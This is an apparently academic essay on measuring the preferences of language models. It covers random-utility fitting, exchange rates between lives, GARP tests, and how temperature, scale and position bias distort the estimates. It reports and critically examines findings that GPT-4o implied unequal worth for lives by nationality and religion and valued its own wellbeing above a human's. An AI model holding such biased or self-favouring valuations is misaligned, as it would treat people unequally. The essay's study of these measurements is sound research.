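A random utility model can fit choices among three options as long as the choice rates around any cycle, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, sum to no more than 2, an average of two thirds. A chooser who tosses a coin every time meets this condition, with a sum of 1.5. So does one who makes each of those three choices 60% of the time, for a sum of 1.8, even though its majority choices form a cycle. With more options, the condition must hold for every group of three, and with six or more there are further conditions.

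The Thurstonian model is stricter because it assumes that utilities are independent and normally distributed. The outcome with the higher mean must win more than half the time, which rules out a cycle where a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each 60% of the time. If a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a must beat c at a rate no lower than the smaller of those two win rates.

The separate variances still give the Thurstonian model some freedom to fit the data. Suppose a beats b 70% of the time, b beats c 70% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. The logit model predicts about 85% for the last pair, so it cannot match the data exactly. A Thurstonian model can, if b has a variance of about 0.29 and the other two have a variance of 1. A perfect fit to these three shares alone would not be evidence for the model.

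With 500 outcomes, the fit is much more constrained, because 1,000 numbers have to reproduce 8,965 shares and then predict pairs that were not used in the fitting. An accuracy of 92% is strong evidence that GPT-4o's answers follow something close to a single ranking. But most randomly drawn pairs are easy to predict. Nearly anyone would prefer a kayak to an asteroid that devastates the Earth, and correct predictions on such pairs raise the overall accuracy. High overall accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about close pairs, such as the same number of lives saved in two different countries.

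A model can also rank outcomes consistently by something other than how much it values them. If a program scored each sentence by how pleasant it sounded and always chose the higher score, its choices would have no cycles and would be almost perfectly predictable. The same would be true of a program that guessed which outcome most people would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have increasingly similar utilities, and they suggest that overlapping training data is the reason. This finding fits their view that the models are acquiring similar values, but it fits equally well with the models getting better at predicting the same human opinions.

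### When noisy choices recover a utility function

*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) studies how to recover a utility function from noisy choices. It defines recovery as estimates that converge to the true function as the number of choices grows. The paper points out that even when only one utility function represents the preferences, estimates can agree with larger and larger sets of choices and still converge to the wrong function.

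Their positive results concern bets that pay different amounts of money depending on what happens. They rely on conditions that an experimenter can partly control:

- The options have an objective direction of improvement. A bet that pays more than another in every circumstance is better, and the chooser's preferences respect this.
- The experimenter draws the choice problems at random.
- Whenever the chooser prefers x to y, x is the more likely choice, by a margin that does not shrink towards zero.

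Beyond this, the chooser's mistakes can take almost any form, and some pairs can produce more of them than others. This is a much weaker assumption than assuming a normal or Gumbel distribution, so it supports weaker conclusions. If the chooser picks one option 90% of the time in one pair and 70% of the time in another, the first pair need not have the larger difference in utility, because the second may be more confusing.

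The 500 outcomes have no objective order from worse to better, since nothing makes a horse objectively better than a kayak. Because the list is finite, enough choices can still reveal the model's ranking, provided that the model favours the preferred outcome in every pair. In Mazeika and colleagues' fit, however, the distances between outcomes depend on the assumption that errors are normally distributed.

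Lotteries provide a separate check on those distances. From a model's choices, the researchers estimated the utility of options such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They then compared it with the average of the utilities of $100 and of nothing. The two numbers should match if the distances are meaningful and the model's choices follow expected utility. The average error fell steeply as models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.87. The plotted errors still run from roughly 0.3 to 1, while the utilities mostly lie between −3 and 3. An error of 0.3 can matter a great deal when two outcomes have similar utilities, though it hardly matters when comparing a kayak with an asteroid.

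Some outcomes, such as amounts of money, have an objective order. The fitting program could have used the fact that more money is better than less, but it treated every amount as a separate outcome. A critic who reran the published code found that the fitted utilities were sometimes higher for $600,000 than for $800,000, although the models generally choose the larger sum when asked directly. Mazeika replied that asking about every pair usually puts the amounts in the right order, and that utilities fitted from fewer pairs correlate at above 90% with those from the full set. That is good enough for a broad ranking, but a wrongly ordered amount also distorts the estimates for everything compared with it, and building in the rule that more is better would have had no downside.

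### Comparing models with random choosers

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) used a test that doesn't need an error distribution. The test comes from revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that studies whether any utility function could explain a set of choices. Its central condition is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Roughly, a chooser who takes x when y is available must not show the opposite preference in another choice, either directly or through a chain of other options. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that consumers' choices satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function explains them.

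Seror asked 39 models five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to hide the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to use personal data without consent for a large social benefit. The answers ran from 0 to 5. In each of 161 rounds, the model chose one of 100 ready-made combinations of five answers. Each round had a different linear constraint, so moving one answer in a certain direction limited the others, much as buying cheese leaves a shopper less money for bread. Seror supplied the combinations because models often made arithmetic mistakes when they had to work out the constraint themselves.

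A simple pass or fail would have been too harsh, since the 100 combinations might leave out the one that a perfectly consistent model would have picked. So Seror computed an index of how closely each model satisfied GARP, and compared it with the same index for many artificial datasets made by picking at random from the same lists of combinations. A model passed at the 5% level if its index was higher than those of 95% of the random datasets.

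In the April 2025 version of the paper, two models passed at the 1% level, five more at the 5% level and another two at the 10% level. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would be expected to pass at the 5% level, but seven did. The other 30 models did not pass even at the 10% level. Seror emphasises in the abstract that every major provider had at least one model with roughly stable moral preferences, but it is equally accurate that the test could not distinguish most of the models from random choosers.

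The models look much less consistent here than they did with paired outcomes, even though the two sets of models overlap in age and type. But the tasks differ a lot. Choosing among 100 similar rows of numbers is harder than choosing between a kayak and an asteroid, and a model with firm moral views might still express them badly in that format. Seror's results also don't show consistency rising steadily with ability. The seven models that passed at the 5% level include Claude 3 Sonnet and an early version of GPT-4, but also the far smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

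Random datasets show how hard a test is to pass. The coin-tossing program in Mazeika and colleagues' study serves the same purpose, but it is a weak baseline because a model can beat it just by distinguishing good news from bad. Ranking the 500 sentences by how positive they sound would give a stronger baseline. If that ranking predicted GPT-4o's choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities do, there would be less reason to describe those utilities as a system of values.

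### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely repeated results of the study are exchange rates. To estimate them, Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes that combine a number with a group, such as a certain number of people in a certain country being saved from a terminal illness. They first fitted a separate utility to every such outcome. Then they drew a curve through the utilities for each group:

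U = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of people, the slope a is how strongly utility depends on N, and b is the utility of saving one person. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 person to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The curves generally fitted closely, and the researchers dropped groups whose curves did not.

Suppose that the curves for Japan and the United States have the same slope. The model is indifferent between saving N Japanese people and M Americans when

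a ln N + b(Japan) = a ln M + b(US)

Rearranging gives the exchange rate:

M/N = exp( (b(Japan) − b(US)) / a )

The rate grows exponentially with the utility gap divided by the slope, so a slight preference between countries produces a very large rate if the slope is small.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the slope is 0.25 and every outcome has a variance of 1. An exchange rate of ten Americans to one Japanese person then requires a utility gap of 0.25 × ln 10, or 0.58, between groups of equal size. With that gap, the model saves the Japanese group over an equally large American group with probability Φ(0.58/√2), or about 66%. By the same formula, it would choose to save ten Japanese people rather than one only 66% of the time. Describing this model as willing to sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person is odd, because its choices barely depend on the number of people saved.

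The table extends the example to other slopes. The second column gives the share of answers in which the model saves ten people rather than one from the same country. The remaining columns give the exchange rate implied by different choice shares when both options save the same number of people.

| Slope a | Saves ten over one | Rate at 55% | Rate at 60% | Rate at 66% | Rate at 70% | Rate at 80% |
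|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66% | 2.0 | 4.2 | 10 | 19 | 117 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 11 |
| 1 | 95% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

In the first row, increasing the share from 60% to 70% raises the rate from about 4 to about 19. With twenty answers per pair, changing two answers shifts the share by that much. A real fit is more precise because it combines many pairs, but any bias that affects all the questions about one group will produce a larger bias in the rate.

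The real curves also have different slopes for different groups, so no single exchange rate exists. If Japan's slope is 0.25 and America's is 0.30, with the same gap of 0.58 at one person, one Japanese person is worth 6.8 Americans, but a thousand Japanese people are worth only about 2,150 Americans, or 2.2 each. A published figure such as "ten to one" has to summarise a range of rates.

For GPT-4o, the study reports exchange rates of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life and ten Christian lives to one atheist life. Pakistani lives ranked above Chinese lives, which ranked above American lives. The researchers note that the same model may answer that it has no such preference when asked directly, and they interpret the rates as evidence of hidden bias. A modest tendency to favor one group in forced choices could also produce both the rates and the denials.

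### Objections and replies

Critics objected soon after publication that the models may have interpreted the question differently than the researchers intended. The question is which of two observations about the world the model would prefer, and the prompt doesn't state that choosing one prevents the other. A model could take this as a question about which piece of news is more welcome. News that someone in some country has been saved from an illness also implies that the person was ill, and how surprising or upsetting that is may differ between countries.

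One critic tested this by rewording each option to state both who would be saved and that the people in the other option would die. GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7, and its rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The clearer wording removed most of the difference, but GPT-4o still ranked American lives below Japanese lives and Christian lives below atheist lives.

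Mazeika replied that the prompt was meant to compare states of the world implied by a piece of news, relative to what the model already assumes. Adding the deaths changes the states being described, so he would not expect identical utilities. Mazeika and colleagues list a related limitation in the later conference version of the paper. A model that already believes cancer has been cured may give little utility to the observation that it has been, so utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable.

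This reply defends the fitting method but undermines the paper's description of its results. If the utilities belong to pieces of news, the exchange rates also compare pieces of news, so "willing to trade off roughly 10 lives" misdescribes them. The version that states who dies is better evidence of how GPT-4o would treat people from different countries, although it still only collects answers to a questionnaire.

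Others doubted that forced choices about imaginary rescues reveal much about how a model would advise a charity or run a company. A person who found the question offensive might pick an answer just to get past it. Mazeika compared the results to someone saying they hate people from a certain country, which would be worrying even without proof that they would act on it. He also pointed to an experiment with open-ended questions, in which the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The comparison with hatred would be more convincing if the models had volunteered their views, but in the forced choices they had to pick one of two options and could not decline. The paper also concedes that utilities are an awkward way to express moral rules, such as a refusal to rank lives.

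Another dispute is over the claim that GPT-4o is selfish because it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The questions offered years of healthy life to various people and to "You", which the researchers took to mean GPT-4o. A critic found that the smaller GPT-4o mini valued these years much more for "You" than for "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". The model may have answered as if "You" meant a human reading the question rather than itself.

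In the same discussion, Mazeika conceded that the models do not have a single utility function and that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. He compared the utilities measured without and with reasoning to quick and considered human judgements. Most leading models now reason before they answer difficult questions, so the 2025 rates probably describe a way of answering that is becoming less common.

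In October 2025, the online magazine Pirate Wires published a rerun of the exchange-rate experiment with newer models and with groups defined by race, sex and immigration status. Only Grok 4 Fast's choices implied roughly equal values for people across race and sex. The rerun used a similar method, so the objections about the prompt and the slope apply to it too. The values for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" also differed greatly, although the terms refer to largely the same people. A utility attached to lives should be about the same for both, so the difference suggests that the models were responding at least partly to the tone of the words.

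## Temperature and the scale of estimated utilities

In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio study, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 70B make almost the same trade-off between risk and return, with risk-aversion estimates of 0.0045 and 0.0048. But the estimates imply that when one portfolio is better by the equivalent of five percentage points of return, Gemma picks it more than 99.9% of the time and Llama 69%. The difference comes from the scale, which is nine times as large for Gemma. The choice shares alone don't justify concluding that Gemma cares more about money or has more coherent preferences.

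### What choices reveal

Suppose that utility is a weighted sum of an option's attributes, V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … A researcher who fits a logit model to a set of answers gets one coefficient for each attribute:

b₁ = κw₁/τ, b₂ = κw₂/τ, …

Every coefficient contains the same factor, κ/τ, the scale divided by the temperature. If all the weights double while either κ halves or τ doubles, the coefficients stay the same, and so do the predicted probabilities for every possible question. Collecting more answers therefore can't show which values are right. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels the factor, since b₁/b₂ = w₁/w₂.

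Knowing the temperature or reading the scores directly removes τ from the problem, but κ still can't be separated from the weights, so researchers have to choose a unit. Buchanan and Foster set the weight on expected return to 1, so their κ is the change in score for each percentage point of return. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Thurstonian models need a unit too, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits a Thurstonian model separately for each language model and each type of outcome, then shifts the utilities so that they average zero. This fixes the zero point but not the unit, so a utility of 2 need not mean the same thing for different language models.

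Comparing raw coefficients across models can be misleading, as the hotel study by Reusens and colleagues shows. Gemini 3.1 Pro's coefficient for club access was about five times Llama 3.3 70B's (9.94 against 1.94), but its price coefficient was about eleven times as large (−13.25 against −1.17). When divided by the price coefficients, the estimates imply that Gemini would pay HK$849 a night for club access and Llama HK$1,874.

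Ratios become unstable when the denominator is close to zero. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's willingness to pay for club access was estimated at about HK$92,600 a night, although no room in the study cost more than HK$3,200. Price barely affected its choices, so the calculation divided by a very small number.

### Comparing two groups of choosers

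The same problem arises in surveys of people. If one group fills in a longer or more confusing questionnaire, its answers will be noisier and all of its coefficients will be smaller, even if both groups want the same things. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published the standard way of handling this in 1993. Their rule is to let the scales differ before testing whether the weights do:

1. Fit a logit model to each group separately and add up the two log-likelihoods.
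2. Fit both groups together with one set of weights, but let a single factor multiply all the weights of one group.
3. Compare the two fits. If the joint model fits much worse, the groups have different weights, and the difference between them is more than one of scale.
4. If the joint model fits about as well, fix the factor at 1 and fit again. If the fit now gets much worse, the groups share the same weights but have different scales.

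With K weights, the separate models have 2K parameters in total and the joint model has K + 1. In step 3 the researcher therefore compares twice the gap in log-likelihood to a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. A quick visual check is to plot one group's coefficients against the other's. If only the scales differ, the points lie close to a straight line through the origin whose slope is the ratio of the scales.

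Buchanan and Foster's estimates allow a rough version of this test, which they did not run themselves. Gemma 4's coefficient on return is 9.2 times that of Llama 3.1 70B, and its coefficient on risk is 8.4 times as large. Multiplying both of Llama's coefficients by about nine therefore nearly gives Gemma's. The estimates are precise enough that a formal test would probably still reject exactly equal weights, but the difference has little practical importance. For Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two ratios are 8.1 and 2.7. No single factor fits both even roughly, so these models weigh risk differently.

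The method assumes that everyone in a group has the same weights. Variation in weights within a group can also shrink the coefficients, and separating this effect from scale requires a mixed logit.

### When a larger scale looks like coherence

A larger scale can also make a model look more consistent. Take three options a, b and c with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and set κ/τ to 1. The logit model chooses a over b 73.1% of the time, b over c 73.1% of the time and a over c 88.1% of the time. Now ask each question once. The answers form a cycle if a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, or if all three results are reversed:

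0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119 = 0.064

0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881 = 0.064

In total, 12.7% of these triads (sets of three comparisons) form a cycle. With the same utilities but a scale four times as large, only about 0.065% do, or one in 1,500.

| Scale (κ/τ) | Average share for the better option | Triads that cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 21% |
| 1 | 78% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 91% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 99% | 0.065% |

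A user can move down this table just by lowering the temperature, but that doesn't seem to make the model's preferences more coherent.

This matters for two findings of Mazeika and colleagues, that larger models are more decisive and have fewer preference cycles. They measured the probability of a cycle in sampled preferences, which depends on scale. GPT-4o's average share of 90.3% and cycle rate of about 2.5% are close to those in the row for a scale of 2. The match is partly luck, since the 500 outcomes are not evenly spaced. But it shows that GPT-4o's cycle rate is about what a single fixed ranking would produce at its level of decisiveness.

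However, a large scale cannot create an ordering. If a model firmly favoured one option in every pair but the favourites followed no pattern, a quarter of triads would cycle on average. GPT-4o's low cycle rate is therefore good evidence that it has a ranking. Cycle rates also fall from small models to large ones, but this is much weaker evidence that large models have more orderly rankings, because a small model could have an equally orderly ranking and a smaller scale.

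Multiplying the scale never changes which option a model is more likely to choose, but researchers have to estimate that majority choice from a limited number of answers. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies Mazeika and colleagues' method to 144 scenarios about education, collected ten answers for each pair. If the true share is 60%, the wrong option wins a majority of ten answers 17% of the time and ties another 20%. With four times the scale, the share becomes 84% and the wrong option wins only 0.2% of the time. These errors can produce false cycles and lower a fitted utility function's accuracy on held-out pairs, so both measures can improve with scale even when they use only majorities.

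Score gaps solve this, because the sign of a gap shows the majority choice without any sampling. Buchanan and Foster's transitivity index uses only the signs, after averaging out the effect of option order. Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest scale in their study and scores 0.994, while Gemma 4 has the largest and scores 0.968. Single sampled answers would reverse this ranking. For three portfolios with utilities five percentage points apart, the estimated scales imply a cycle rate of 24% for Llama and less than one in a million for Gemma.

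The logit model also predicts, at any scale, that the score gap between options A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. A researcher can test this by dividing any discrepancy by the size of the gaps, which cancels the scale.

Buchanan and Foster also changed the scale directly. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same almost risk-neutral utility function, with target scales of 1, 2 and 4. The estimated scales were 1.00, 2.00 and 3.99, and all three models had a perfect transitivity index. Choices based on single answers would still form cycles among equally risky portfolios with returns one point apart, at about the rates in the last three rows of the table.

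On some measures, a larger scale makes a model look less coherent. Buchanan and Foster's index of IIA falls when adding a third portfolio changes the score gap between the original two, and a larger scale magnifies any such change. Across the three trained models, the index fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50 as the scale rose. If the third portfolio had shifted the utilities equally in all three models, the last figure would have been about 0.80, so scale explains only part of the drop.

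### How much scale varies

Across the twelve models in the portfolio study, estimates of the scale κ range from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B, a factor of 38, while estimates of risk aversion differ by less than a factor of four. At these values of κ, Llama would choose a portfolio worth one extra percentage point of return 51% of the time, and Gemma would choose it 81% of the time.

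Within a family, larger models tend to have larger scales. Llama's scale rises fourfold from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, and Qwen's doubles from 8 billion to 14 billion. The pattern does not hold across families, since Llama 3.1 70B has about half the scale of Qwen 3 8B. Claude 4.6 Sonnet also has a lower scale (0.284) than the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.393).

The scale also changes with the prompt. The table shows κ for the four models Buchanan and Foster tested, under three prompt wordings and when the model reasons before answering.

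| Model | Original wording | Compact layout | Neutral wording | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.182 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.115 | 0.111 | 0.237 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.236 | 0.330 | 0.260 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.326 | 0.186 | 0.608 |

Reasoning raised the scale of all four models, more than fourfold for Llama but by only 4% for Gemma 2. A model that reasons may therefore look more decisive and less prone to cycles than the same model answering without reasoning, even if it ranks the portfolios identically. Because the scale varies with the prompt, how strongly a model holds its preferences in general can't be measured by a single number.

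The estimates for proprietary models come from sampled answers, so they are not quite comparable with those for open-weight models, which come from a regression on scores. The regression separates the scale from whatever the quadratic formula misses. In sampled answers, anything the formula misses looks like extra randomness and lowers the estimated scale.

### Comparing utilities across models

Scale also complicates Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models have more similar utilities. One of their measures, the standard deviation of each outcome's utility across models of similar ability, makes sense only if the models' utilities share a unit. Their other measure, cosine similarity, avoids this problem because multiplying all of a model's utilities by a constant does not change it.

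Cosine similarity still depends on how precisely each model's utilities are measured. For utilities that average zero, it equals the correlation, which noise lowers. If two models have identical true utilities, the expected correlation between their estimates is 0.70 when noise accounts for 30% of the variance in each set, and 0.95 when it accounts for 5%. A model with a small scale gives answers closer to 50:50, so the same number of questions measures its utilities less precisely. Some of the apparent convergence may therefore come from better measurement of the larger models. Mazeika and colleagues could check this by splitting each model's answers in half, fitting utilities to each half and correlating the two sets of estimates.

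Rank correlations and exchange rates don't depend on the unit either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* checked whether its fitted utilities rose with the number of people or animals saved. The average rank correlation was 0.9998, so the utilities ordered the quantities almost perfectly. An exchange rate between lives is a gap in utility divided by a slope, and the scale multiplies both, so it cancels. GPT-4o's exchange rates therefore can't be explained by its decisiveness, although, as with any ratio, small errors in the slope can change them a lot when the slope is small.

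### Experiments with temperature

Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at several temperatures and found correlations above 0.99 between the fitted means. They concluded that the number of answers per question affects the estimates more than temperature does.

The result shows that the relative positions of the outcomes are stable, but it does not show whether the scale changes. If every utility in one list is three times the corresponding utility in another, the correlation is still 1. Simple theory predicts this kind of uniform rescaling, since temperature divides every score gap by the same number. A researcher could detect a change of scale by dividing the gaps between fitted means by the fitted standard deviations and comparing the results across temperatures.

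When answers are averaged over the two option orders, lowering the temperature can make some pairs look more decisive and others less so. Suppose the preferred option's score is higher by 1, but the label "A" adds 3 to the score of whichever option is listed first. At a temperature of 1, the preferred option gets 98% of the answers when it is listed first and 12% when it is listed second, for an average of 55%. Halving the temperature changes these shares to almost 100% and 2%, so the average falls to 51%. Without the label's advantage, the share would have risen from 73% to 88%. The high correlations suggest that too few pairs looked less decisive at lower temperatures to disrupt the overall ranking.

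Helzner estimated the scale at five temperatures. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each made 300 choices per temperature in two tasks. In one task they selected insurance claims for investigation, and in the other they chose between bets on urns whose contents were partly unknown. The models wrote an assessment of every claim or bet before choosing among them. Helzner fitted a logit model in which a sensitivity parameter multiplies expected utility. With utilities fixed to run from 0 to 1, sensitivity corresponds to κ/τ.

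For GPT-4o, sensitivity fell as temperature rose in both tasks, with a probability of at least 98% that the overall slope was negative. The table shows the estimates for the urn task beside two simple predictions. The first assumes that the sampler is the only source of randomness, so that sensitivity is proportional to 1/τ, and starts from the estimate at a temperature of 1. The second adds a source of error that does not depend on temperature:

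1/sensitivity² = c + dτ²

The constants c and d are set to match the estimates at temperatures of 0 and 1.

| Temperature | Estimated sensitivity | Sampler only | Sampler plus constant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | infinite | 110 (matched) |
| 0.3 | 107 | 280 | 107 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 120 | 95 |
| 1.0 | 84 | 84 (matched) | 84 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 56 | 68 |

The sampler alone cannot explain the sensitivities estimated at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.3, it predicts a sensitivity of 280, far above Helzner's 90% interval of 73 to 164. Adding a constant error brings the predictions inside the intervals at every temperature, though the intervals are wide and the formula is only a rough guide. The extra error probably reflects aspects of GPT-4o's choices that the fitted utilities miss. On these numbers, it accounts for more than half of the total error variance at a temperature of 1, so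 correcting an estimated scale for temperature would not recover the score gaps.

Temperature could also have changed the written assessments. Helzner notes that the estimates describe the whole process, from the first assessment to the final choice, so the decline for GPT-4o can't be attributed to any one stage.

The results for Claude were inconclusive. In the insurance task, its estimates were 71, 53, 73, 71 and 55 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, with no clear trend. But the experiment could reliably detect only a fall of about 36 per unit of temperature, so it could have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's fall of about 25 in the same task. Helzner warns against reading a higher sensitivity as greater rationality, since a chooser that reliably maximises something other than the fitted expected utility would get a low estimate.

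Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents can choose the temperature by comparing the results with human data. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) tried nine temperatures from 0.4 to 1.2. At low temperatures, the simulated answers clustered on too few points of the rating scale. As the temperature rose, their spread became closer to that of the human answers. A study of a model's own preferences has no comparable data to match, so no temperature gives the "true" strength of a preference. Researchers can only report the temperature and keep it constant.

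### Temperature zero and restricted sampling

At a temperature of 0, repeating a question adds no information, because the model always chooses the option with the higher score. Sun and Zhang illustrate the loss of information with two hypothetical price cuts. If a cut raises the probability of choosing Pampers from 49% to 51%, the answer switches to Pampers and the model looks very sensitive to price. If a cut raises it from 1% to 49%, the answer stays the same and the model looks indifferent to price.

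Researchers can still fit a logit model at temperature 0 if they ask many different questions, as Reusens and colleagues did with hotel rooms. The scale then reflects only how well the formula explains the choices. The formula fitted Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices best and Llama 3.3 70B's worst, which helps explain why Gemini's coefficients were so much larger.

If the formula gives the chosen option the highest utility every time, the coefficients have no finite estimate, because larger coefficients always fit better. A fitting program will stop at some large value that depends on its stopping rule. Helzner avoids infinite estimates by starting from a prior distribution over plausible sensitivities. But when every choice is the best one, the prior largely determines how high the estimate is.

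Estimates can go wrong before this point. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheaper room in more than 95% of the 240 choices, which left little information about the other features. The estimates for Llama implied that it would pay HK$190 a night to avoid club access.

Top-p sampling causes a different distortion. Suppose that the cutoff is 0.9 and only the two labels have any probability. If "A" has a probability of 88%, the sampler keeps both labels and returns "A" 88% of the time. If "A" has a probability of 92%, the sampler keeps only "A" and returns it every time. A small change in utility can therefore move the observed share from 88% to 100%. A logit curve has no such jump, and a researcher who fits one to these shares will tend to overestimate the scale.

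Researchers can't always choose these settings. Reusens and colleagues left out the GPT-5 family because it did not support a temperature of 0, and Helzner could not test Claude above 1.0 because Anthropic's interface did not allow it. Buchanan and Foster could get token probabilities from Google but not from Anthropic. If a provider does not disclose the temperature, a difference in scale between two companies' models may come from their settings. Ratios of weights remain usable if the settings stay fixed throughout the study and the sampler discards nothing.

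### Why risk preferences need extra care

Scale causes another problem when the researcher estimates risk aversion. Apesteguia and Ballester showed that utility gaps can shrink as risk aversion rises, so a more cautious chooser can appear more likely to take a risk.

Consider a choice between 8 tokens for certain and a coin toss that pays 20 tokens or nothing. A common utility function for money is

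u(x) = (1 − exp(−ax)) / a

where x is the payoff and a larger a means greater risk aversion. The table shows the sure amount that would be exactly as good as the coin toss, the utility advantage of the 8 tokens, and the share of answers that favour them when the scale is 1.

| Risk aversion a | Sure amount equal to the toss | Utility advantage of 8 tokens | Share choosing 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
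| 0.05 | 7.6 | 0.27 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 1.18 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.96 | 72% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 56% |

The second column falls steadily, so each chooser likes the coin toss less than the chooser in the row above does. But the share that takes the sure tokens rises and then falls. It falls because no payoff can have a utility above 1/a, so all the utilities move closer together as a rises. As a result, a share of about 57% fits both a chooser who is almost indifferent between the options and one who would give up the coin toss for a third of a token.

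Buchanan and Foster's linear formula avoids this problem. Another solution, which Helzner attributes to the economist Nathaniel Wilcox, is to rescale the utilities in each choice so that the best possible payoff has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. In the example, the advantage of the sure tokens then rises from 0.02 in the first row to 0.50 in the last. Helzner uses a single rescaling for all the choices in a task, which works because they share the same set of possible outcomes. Utilities from two studies with different outcomes would still be in different units, so the studies' sensitivity estimates would not be comparable.

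## Effects of option order, labels and wording

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather receive $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" both when the money was listed first and when the car was. The two answers contradict each other if read as preferences between money and a car, so the label "A" or its position in the list must have influenced the choice.

### Position bias in the utility equation

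As in the portfolio regression, let α be the constant advantage of the label "A", and let d be the model's preference for the money over the car, in score units. The score of "A" minus the score of "B" is then

money first: d + α

car first: −d + α

Half the difference between these gaps is d, and half their sum is α.

Suppose the gaps are 2.5 with the money first and 1.5 with the car first. The preference for the money is (2.5 − 1.5)/2 = 0.5, and the advantage of the label is (2.5 + 1.5)/2 = 2. At temperature zero this model answers "A" both times, as GPT-4o did, and a researcher who sees only the answers will find no preference.

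Sampling at a temperature of 1 recovers part of the preference. The model takes the money 92% of the time when it comes first and 18% of the time when it comes second, for an average of 55%. Without position bias, a preference of 0.5 in log-odds would produce a share of 62%, so averaging the shares from the two orders understates the preference. Converting each share to log-odds before averaging avoids this, since 2.5 and −1.5 average to 0.5. Adding a constant for the label to the fitted model also avoids it, and Buchanan and Foster do this for the proprietary models in their portfolio study.

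The correction works only if α is the same in both orders. If the label's advantage were 2 with the money first but 1 with the car first, the gaps would be 2.5 and 0.5, and half their difference would be 1, twice the true preference of 0.5. Repeating the question would not reveal the error, because two gaps cannot determine three unknowns, the preference and the label's advantage in each order.

The advantage can differ between pairs of options without causing this problem, and it does in Buchanan and Foster's data. Qwen 3 8B favoured "A" by an average of 0.30 on the menus selected for estimation, but favoured "B" by 0.97 on menus drawn at random. A single published figure for a model's position bias is therefore an average over particular questions. Buchanan and Foster always labelled the first option "A", so these figures combine the effects of letter and position. They also tried random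 tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that the letter itself matters little.

### Indifference or bias

Mazeika and colleagues interpret a model that answers "A" in both orders as indifferent, reasoning that it falls back on a fixed reply because a forced choice gives it no way to express indifference. In a choice between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o took the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both when they lowered it to $1,000. In a sample of five pairs on which each model had no firm preference, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Utilities fitted to answers averaged over both orders also predicted held-out choices much better than those fitted without averaging.

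A different explanation is that the label always has an advantage, which decides the answer whenever the options are close enough. The table shows the effect of a constant advantage of 2 on invented preferences.

| Sum offered | Preference for the money | Gap, money first | Gap, car first | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −3 | −1 | 5 | Car both times |
| $3,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | "A" both times |
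| $10,000 | 3 | 5 | −1 | Money both times |

These answers come from GPT-4o, but the model in the table is never indifferent. The better fit doesn't resolve the question either, because averaging over orders both cancels a constant bias and turns a fixed reply into a 50:50 split.

Buchanan and Foster measured how often position decides the outcome. They tested each of seven open-weight models on 180 pairs of portfolios of each of three types, and counted the pairs in which the model favoured the same label in both orders. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs with equal estimated utility, ranging from 27% for Gemma 2 9B to 59% for Llama 3.1 70B. Both explanations predict this pattern. In that 14% of trade-offs, the order of the list determined which portfolio the investor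 would get, which contradicts a remark in the paper's main text that position bias matters only between identical portfolios and so has no economic consequence.

The size of the label's advantage could distinguish the two explanations. A constant bias is equally large for close and distant options, while a fixed reply used to express indifference should appear only when the options are nearly equal. Buchanan and Foster's figures allow a rough check. Buchanan and Foster showed each model pairs of identical portfolios, so any score gap must come from the label. They also reported an index that can be used to calculate a minimum average gap.

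| Model | Label gap, identical portfolios (at least) | Average label advantage, estimation menus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 10 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.1 | 0.4 |
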